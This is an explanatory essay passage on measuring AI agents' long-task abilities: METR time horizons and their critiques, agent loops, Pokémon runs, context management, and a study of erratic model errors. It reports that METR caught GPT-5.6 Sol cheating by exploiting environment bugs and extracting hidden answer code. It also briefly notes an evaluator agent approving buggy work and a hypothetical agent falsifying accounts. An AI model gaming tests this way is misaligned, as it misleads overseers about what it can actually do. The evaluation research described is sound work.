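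The figure for Opus 4.6 shows how fragile any single estimate is. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated about 14.5 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a software mistake that had penalized steep curves, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, and for strong models a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task.

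In a research note, a METR researcher then tried other reasonable ways to analyze the same data. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record would have been better. This is because a few surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

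Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite had few long tasks and the model could do most of them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026) still concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that progress had been faster than expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been a 24-hour horizon, which already looked much too low by March. Cotra also gave a simpler measure that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Of 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

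By then, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates in its note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder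 tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR's curve treats each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon started in this 2-to-30-minute range, so the early part of METR's trend makes progress look faster than it was. The criticism does much less to weaken the later part of the trend, where horizons grew from one hour to 12.

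Cheating has also become a problem. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent loop. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Some agents were working steadily toward a passing score instead of doing the work it was meant to measure.

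On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

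### Work without a quick test

The November suite also tested judgment. Developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. Such training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as when a researcher picks a new direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speedup was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

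METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its own researchers then scored. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The task is a good test of judgment because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having it. The designer gets no feedback on these decisions during the task, and a flaw may appear only after someone has built and run the evaluation.

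In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September, evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 before its release with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, but it has to notice an argument's weak premise without that kind of check.

Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's staff evidently still did not want to use a borderline design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

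Missing feedback may explain part of this weakness. A model designing an evaluation for METR had to decide what was worth measuring, and the researchers judged its work only at the end. If a model were instead choosing experiments to answer a research question that someone else had set, it could use each result to choose the next experiment. A poor choice would use some computing power, but the model would learn something from it.

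To test how much feedback matters, researchers could let a model try its draft evaluation on a few AI systems, study the results and revise the design. If METR's staff then wanted to use the revised version, the earlier failure would have been due more to a lack of feedback than to a lack of judgment.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results suggest there is a gap, but it is harder to tell whether it is growing. Performance on checkable tasks is measured by task length, from seconds to weeks, while performance on evaluation design is graded against a bar in words such as "clearly below" and "borderline above". Moving from the first of those grades to the second in a year could be slower progress than a tenfold increase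 in task length, or just as fast. The more important division may be between work that returns evidence along the way, which includes some open-ended work, and work that doesn't.

### What agents finish inside AI companies

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, which employees' real tasks often don't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure in March was 23%.

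However, researchers decide which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers get better at spotting suitable work and 72% of the tasks are easy, the rate doubles to 46% entirely because of what they chose to delegate.

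Researchers who trust an agent may instead give it harder work, and OpenAI's evidence points more in this direction. In a September report from the same series, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wrote that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If tasks in the two-to-four-hour group also became more complex, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. A firmer answer would require giving old and new agents the same delegated tasks.

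Agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These failures suggest that agents aren't good at everything a computer can verify, since inference code usually either runs correctly or doesn't. Having a test helps a great deal, but an agent still has to find a solution that passes.

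In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used company data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work. Naam compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can finish with 80% success. For the same models, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. For the strongest models available on 1 September, Naam put the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

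The larger ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam's method infers the 26.7 hours from ECI, a general index of performance on many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached between four and five hours by September, still more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection, which Naam acknowledges, is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. The earlier agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible at any length, say because necessary data was missing, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to about 7 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to about 6.6 hours.

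Even so, Naam is right about the practical point, because missing data and vague instructions are a normal part of work that employers can't exclude. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend is less secure. It rests on how OpenAI's 80% horizon changed between June and October, which is a short period, and the 80% horizon is a sensitive measure. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, success rose from 23% to 46% in about eight months. If success on them declines with length about as steeply as it did for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew between fivefold and sixfold in that time, doubling roughly every three months. That is close to METR's rate, although changes in what researchers delegate make this estimate uncertain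 as well. On these numbers, agents are much weaker at real work than at METR's tasks, but may be improving at both about equally fast.

### From bounded tasks to open-ended goals

These results are strong evidence that language models can stay on course for a long time. When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it observed that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. A long debugging task tests exactly that, because the agent has to remember what it has tried and abandon a theory when the program keeps crashing. In the terms used for the shop agent, it needs persistence and a good deal of adaptation. An agent that looped all night or gave up after a 403 error could not complete a week's worth of such work. We can't tell from the growth alone which part of the agent stack caused it, since the models,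 their training and the loops around them all changed over the same years.

An open-ended mandate such as "make as much money as possible" differs from these tasks because the agent has to choose its own tasks and has no test for whether it has finished or chosen well. A current agent might do well at changing the price of coffee in a shop, because the change produces evidence within a week. Deciding whether the shop should sell coffee at all is closer to designing an evaluation, and the agent may have spent most of the money before the accounts show that the decision was wrong.

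METR's tasks also rarely involve anyone who reacts to the agent, such as a competitor who matches its price cuts, so an agent could have a very long time horizon without ever having planned around one. METR also starts every run afresh, and a model that succeeds half the time gets full credit for its successes. But a business carries its losses forward, so one ruinous contract can outweigh months of competent work.

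An owner therefore can't use the time horizon to work out how many months an agent could run a shop. Much of a shop's work is short, repeated jobs such as reordering milk, and an agent with a one-hour horizon might do these for a year if its notes are good. A few decisions, such as signing a lease, depend on guesses about customers and rivals many months ahead. An agent with a week-long horizon could probably build the shop's website and stock system by itself, but the owner couldn't judge from METR's score whether to let it sign the lease.

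## Which part improved: model, training, context, memory or agent loop

A few researchers have tried to find out why agents can now work for much longer than AutoGPT did by changing one part of the agent stack and keeping the rest the same. Others have done nearly the same by putting a new model into an old program or giving an old model a new tool.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

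An agent can fail because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or carried out a good plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested only the third kind of failure. The model was given a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it received a word, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the totals after those words should be 12 and 7. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

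The researchers ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. Most of the smaller ones could already do a single step, so the extra size made the models more reliable at it.

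By the compounding-error formula, a model with a steady 99% accuracy would have lasted 69 turns. These models fell well short of that, and their accuracy also dropped as the run went on. Either the length of the history or the mistakes in it could have caused the drop. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the history with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the history had no errors, so length hardly hurt them. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of wrong sums makes another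 wrong sum more likely.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could reliably add more than six numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, could add over 100. At 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Taking a majority vote among many quick answers helped only slightly for the same number of tokens, so the benefit came from working through the steps in order and not just from more computation.

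Deleting old turns takes less compute, and Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it saw only the most recent ones. That works for a running total because the next step needs only the latest figure, but an agent running a shop might need to remember a lease it signed months ago. Telling models to recheck their totals was less useful. Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

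Adding numbers is much simpler than running a business, so Sinha and colleagues also read through records of failed agents in three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of failures in GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% in WebShop, an online-shopping test, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are judgments from reading, not measurements. One WebShop agent got stuck in an endless loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, much like the failures reported for AutoGPT in 2023.

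### A new model in the old loop, and an old model in a new one

In January 2026 METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check that the move hadn't distorted its results, METR measured the 50% time horizons of five models, in minutes, on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
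| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Moving a model between Vivaria and Inspect changed its time horizon by a factor of about 1.5 at most. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.5 multiplied the horizon by 31 in Vivaria and by 45 in Inspect. METR doesn't use an identical loop for every model, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but differences in the loop probably don't explain such a large gap.

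*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* instead credits much of the recent improvement in everyday use to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. It criticizes METR for testing models only in its own, probably worse, agent loops, but a commenter pointed out that METR had tested both products.

METR had also just tested them again in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compares each product with one of METR's general-purpose loops, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a minimal loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the loop runs the highest-rated one. Claude Code can start extra agents to search or plan, and both products give the model much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list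 on long tasks.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the agent loop METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step to-do list, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher suspected that the model tended to avoid unchecking items it had already checked off. If so, the list helped it persist but made it worse at adapting.

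Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in as the work proceeds, but METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though nobody was there to reply. A programmer working with these products could therefore get much more out of them than METR measured, and the essay may be right about everyday use.

The loop can also greatly affect cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source loops on 50 tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between loops, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

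A better agent loop may help more when the instructions are vague. An Anthropic engineer gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request to build a program for making retro video games. Working alone, the model produced a plausible editor, but the game's characters didn't respond to input. The engineer then ran the same request with three agents: a planner that expanded the sentence into 16 features, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the program and reported bugs. This time the game worked. The second run took six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the first, according to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), so some of the improvement might have come simply from spending more. But the planner and evaluator also supplied complete instructions and a definite standard of success. METR's tasks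 already include both, which could explain why elaborate loops add so little to performance on them.

In early runs, the evaluator found real bugs, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the program. The engineer had to compare its judgments with his own and revise its instructions several times. Even so, he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator criticize its own work, the approach AutoGPT had taken with its "self-criticism" field.

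### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* and *Blue* are nearly identical games in which the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and collects eight badges before the final battles. A language model needs tens of thousands of steps to finish either game, so a run tests whether the model can persist for weeks. David Hershey of Anthropic streamed Claude playing *Red*, and Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, had Gemini play *Blue*.

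By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in about a third as many actions. But Julian Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* (2025) that this evidence couldn't show which model was better. Both models read the game's screen badly, but Gemini's program gave it a text map and more detailed labels. Joel Z was also changing the program during the run. When Gemini got confused in one maze, he told it directly to stay on that floor and solve it, but it left anyway. On 14 April he added a pathfinding tool, which was a second copy of Gemini instructed to work through a standard search algorithm. With this tool and the same model, the agent solved the maze, and it finished the game in May.

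Changing the model within Joel Z's program also had a strong effect, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The report describes the program's other aids, including a critic that reviewed play every 25 turns. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Gemini models have since won with progressively weaker aids, most recently with a program comparable to Claude's.

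Claude took a year longer. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, largely because the key it needed was on the floor and it was convinced that items on the floor were worthless. After 230,000 steps it was stuck in Victory Road, a cave where the player pushes boulders onto switches. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months without working out where the switches were. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it a tool for zooming in on the screen, but it recognized the switches without using it. It also benefited from being able to press more buttons in each step, so its step count is not comparable with those of the earlier models.

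In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a later remake, using only screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent attempt to repeat this with about 800 lines of code and two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting notes. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run ended at its 2,000-turn limit.

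The comparison is clearest for navigation. In 2025 a model needed a special tool to get through a maze in Pokémon, and by 2026 a better model could play without one. But the internet is full of Pokémon walkthroughs, so the game is a poor test of new situations, where models should have the most trouble by Sarah Constantin's argument. Fable 5 wrote down the details of an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it, despite an instruction to ignore what it remembered about Pokémon. Earlier models were trained on the walkthroughs too, so recalling them can't fully explain the improvement, though later models seem to have recalled more.

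### How a run outlasts its context window

If each step of an agent loop adds 2,000 tokens to the history, GPT-4's 8,192-token window holds 4 steps, a 200,000-token window holds 100, and a million-token window holds 500. Xiao's 50-step AutoGPT task would take 100,000 tokens, which is about 12 times GPT-4's window and half of a 200,000-token window. For tasks of this size, a longer window is enough to keep the record of finished work in context.

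A million-token window isn't enough for much longer runs. At the same rate, 230,000 steps of Pokémon would fill it 460 times. Models also recall information less accurately as the window fills, which Anthropic calls "context rot". An agent on a long run therefore has to work with only a small part of its history.

The simplest method is compaction, in which the model summarizes the history and continues from the summary. Joel Z's program did this every 100 turns. A summary can leave out a detail that matters later, so many agents also write notes to files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a further safeguard, a complete log stored outside the context window. The agent can reread any part of the log, so it can recover anything a summary leaves out.

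In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported that compaction alone was not enough for a large software project. Given a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Opus 4.5 tried to write everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the model would start a new session, find that much of the software already worked, and declare the job finished.

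Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, along with a progress log and a script for starting the program. Each later session then followed a fixed routine, which AI Engineer sets out:

1. Read the progress log.
2. Start the program and run a quick test to confirm that it still works.
3. Choose one feature that is still marked as failing.
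4. Build it, then try it in a web browser as a user would.
5. If it works, save the code to the project's version history and mark the feature as passing.
6. Begin a fresh session with an empty context window.

The tests are likely to reveal an error made in one session before other features depend on it, and the version history still holds the last working copy. Each fresh session also starts without the failed attempts that would otherwise fill the model's context, which should reduce self-conditioning.

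A newer model soon made part of this unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic's engineers relied on fresh sessions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Opus 4.5 had largely stopped rushing, so an engineer there dropped the fresh sessions. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped having the model build one feature at a time, and it worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours. He kept the evaluator, which still caught missing features, such as a record button that didn't record.

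Better models also get more out of the same memory. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives scores for three models with the same compaction system on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Adding memory to an unchanged model had a smaller effect. On a related test, a folder for notes raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2%. Letting Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output, so that less irrelevant text entered its context, raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%.

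Notes that Claude models kept while playing Pokémon suggest that more capable models make better use of memory. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got no further than the second town. It had filled 31 files, two of them with almost the same facts about caterpillar-like creatures, and had recorded what characters said instead of what mattered. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 organized files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Anthropic also found that file memory improved Fable 5's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's.

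Notes can preserve mistakes as well as facts. In an early test for the independent FireRed replication, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. The loop's working memory then kept the model stuck, because it followed that note for more than 1,800 turns even though the screen contradicted it. The replication's final instructions told the model to treat its notes as guesses and retest them.

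### Training a model to act

Most of a language model's training text comes from people, and it rarely shows what to do after the kinds of mistakes that language models make. A model acting in a loop may therefore have had little practice at dealing with its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues recount that, as early as 2015, researchers proposed using reinforcement learning for a similar problem, so that the model is exposed to its own errors during training and learns to correct them.

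To train an agent, developers choose tasks that software can score, let the model attempt each one many times, and adjust its parameters to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Suppose an agent tries to open a web page and gets a 403 error. In 90 of 100 attempts it repeats the request and fails, and in the other 10 it logs in and succeeds. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.1. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's score, so each success counts as +0.9 and each failure as −0.1. Training then makes logging in more likely and repeating the request less likely. Over many different tasks, the model may pick up a more general habit of finding out why an action failed before trying it again.

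If all 100 attempts had failed, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing. This kind of training therefore needs tasks that the model can already complete occasionally. A better base model makes more tasks usable for training, which is one reason it's hard to attribute an improvement to either the model or its training alone.

The Qwen3 models that ignored planted errors had been trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering. When Sinha and colleagues merely prompted ordinary models to write out their reasoning, accuracy still fell as the number of planted errors rose. This suggests that training contributed something beyond the reasoning itself. However, the thinking models also no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, which might have weakened the influence of those turns. Kimi K2, which the same paper cites as an agent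 trained with rewards, still made more errors after seeing its own mistakes when it answered without thinking. The experiment tested whether models could avoid being misled by old mistakes, which is easier than finding and repairing them.

Evidence about recovery is less controlled. Viewers of the Pokémon runs thought Opus 4.5 was better than its predecessors at noticing when it was in a loop, and that Opus 4.7 was better still. But Opus 4.7 also gave up on places it could have finished. It left one dark tunnel to fetch an ability to light its way, which it didn't need because its program already marked where it could walk. It changed plans more readily than earlier models but didn't reliably judge when a change was worthwhile. Anthropic has not disclosed what training produced this behavior, so reinforcement learning is only a plausible cause.

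Anthropic's staff say that training replaces some of what the agent loop does. In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, Andrew Wilson described a cycle in which engineers find a weakness, add a workaround to the loop, improve the model in that area, and eventually remove the workaround.

This points to a third explanation of the 2023 failures. GPT-4's developers had trained it to continue text and give helpful answers, but AutoGPT used it to act for hours, which it had little or no training to do. On this view, it looped and froze after an error because it hadn't been trained as an agent.

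This explanation fits the evidence better than short memory or crude loops do. With a loop as simple as ReAct, Opus 4.5 completed tasks that take people hours, and Sonnet 4.5 got little from extra memory that later models used well. Size alone doesn't explain the change either, because very large models still copied their own errors. But newer models differ from GPT-4 in size, reasoning and training all at once, so it is still uncertain how much of the improvement came from practice at acting. A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model no stronger than GPT-4 on multi-step tasks, then run both in AutoGPT's original loop with an 8,192-token window. If the trained copy logged in after a 403 error and the other kept requesting the page, practice would be the main thing the 2023 agents lacked.

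## Controlled tests of coherence: random errors, preferences and goal drift

Longer time horizons show that agents fail less often, but not whether their remaining failures follow a pattern. Two agents might each ruin one shop in ten, one by making a different blunder every time and the other by always giving away the stock. Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory predicts that more capable models will fail more erratically. In early 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this by asking models the same questions many times and measuring how much their mistakes varied.

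### Measuring inconsistent errors

The method splits a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and close to 1 if nearly all of its error comes from variance.

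We can write each answer to a four-option question as four numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). If A is correct, the squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and A's, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option.

Now suppose a model picks A 40% of the time and each of the other options 20% of the time. Its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives a squared bias of 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The other 0.72 is variance, so variance's share of the error is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.60. The same calculation for three other models gives the rest of this table.

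| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40% of the time, errors spread evenly | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Right 90% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Same wrong answer 90% of the time, otherwise right | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Same wrong answer 10% of the time, otherwise right | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

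Of the four models, the worst has the lowest error-incoherence. When a model improves from 40% to 90% accuracy, its error falls by five-sixths and its variance by about three-quarters, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.93 because its bias falls by an even larger fraction.

The last row shows a less obvious problem. Whenever this model fails, it makes the same mistake. Its error-incoherence is still 0.90, because the method counts a mistake mostly as variance if the model usually avoids it. An agent that falsified its accounts in one run out of ten, always in the same way, would also score as highly incoherent. A model with high error-incoherence could therefore still have failures that all serve the same purpose.

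Better accuracy doesn't have to raise the score, though. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and the error over all questions before dividing the total variance by the total error. A model that always answers nine questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth has an average error of 0.2 and an error-incoherence of 0. Whether better models make more erratic errors therefore has to be tested by experiment.

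### What Hägele and colleagues found

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. The tests included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Agents also worked on software problems from SWE-bench, and the models answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. In the multiple-choice tests, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. For software, the researchers compared which of a problem's tests each attempt passed. Their main results use an error formula based on probabilities instead of squared error, but squared error gave similar patterns.

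The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so to check whether difficulty explained this, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

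This comparison keeps the question the same but doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A model that gets confused on one attempt may reason for longer and end up with an unusual answer. Some questions may also have only one answer that looks right at first glance and several that someone could defend at length. The researchers came closer to testing cause when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning is not harmful in itself.

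The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the largest in this test, reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as the models grew, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also became slightly more incoherent with size on the hardest questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

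Hägele and colleagues also built a toy problem in which they knew the goal exactly. An ordinary program generated 20,000 walks toward the lowest point of a long, narrow valley in four dimensions, always taking steps of the same length. They then trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to read a position written in digits and write the program's next step. In the final test, each network took 2,048 steps on its own, starting each step where the last one ended, much as an agent in a loop continues from the results of its earlier actions.

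Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow it reliably through a long series of steps. However, the networks always produced their most likely output, so a second walk from the same start would have been identical. The variance is scatter between walks from 4,096 different starting points, which shows that the networks were unreliable across situations, not that they gave inconsistent answers to one question.

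Averaging several attempts reduced the erratic part of the error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the example model that is right 40% of the time, averaging four attempts would cut variance from 0.72 to 0.18, error from 1.2 to 0.66 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. For the model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, error would fall only from 1.8 to about 1.67.

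Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't reset the world and try again. But it can often think several times before it acts. An agent running a shop could evaluate a lease 32 separate times and sign only if it favored the lease most of the time. This would protect the shop from an occasional odd judgment, but not from a mistaken belief about rents that affected all 32 evaluations.

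### Objections and the researchers' reply

Hägele and colleagues took their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The blogger RobertM disputed this in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, posted in February 2026. RobertM objected that, under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but this is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the paper emphasized the wrong results on size, since incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most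 of the experiments. With Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM added that the small networks in the toy problem had a large bias because they lacked the ability to reach the target, so we can learn little from their failures about capable systems with the wrong aim.

In a reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of this and said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion. They had studied whether a model's errors match across separate attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within one run fit together. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the accompanying blog post now calls its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues still defend the result about length, which they call their most robust. They also argue that developers work to reduce a model's total error but do little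 to change the mix of consistent and erratic errors, so the errors that remain may well be erratic.

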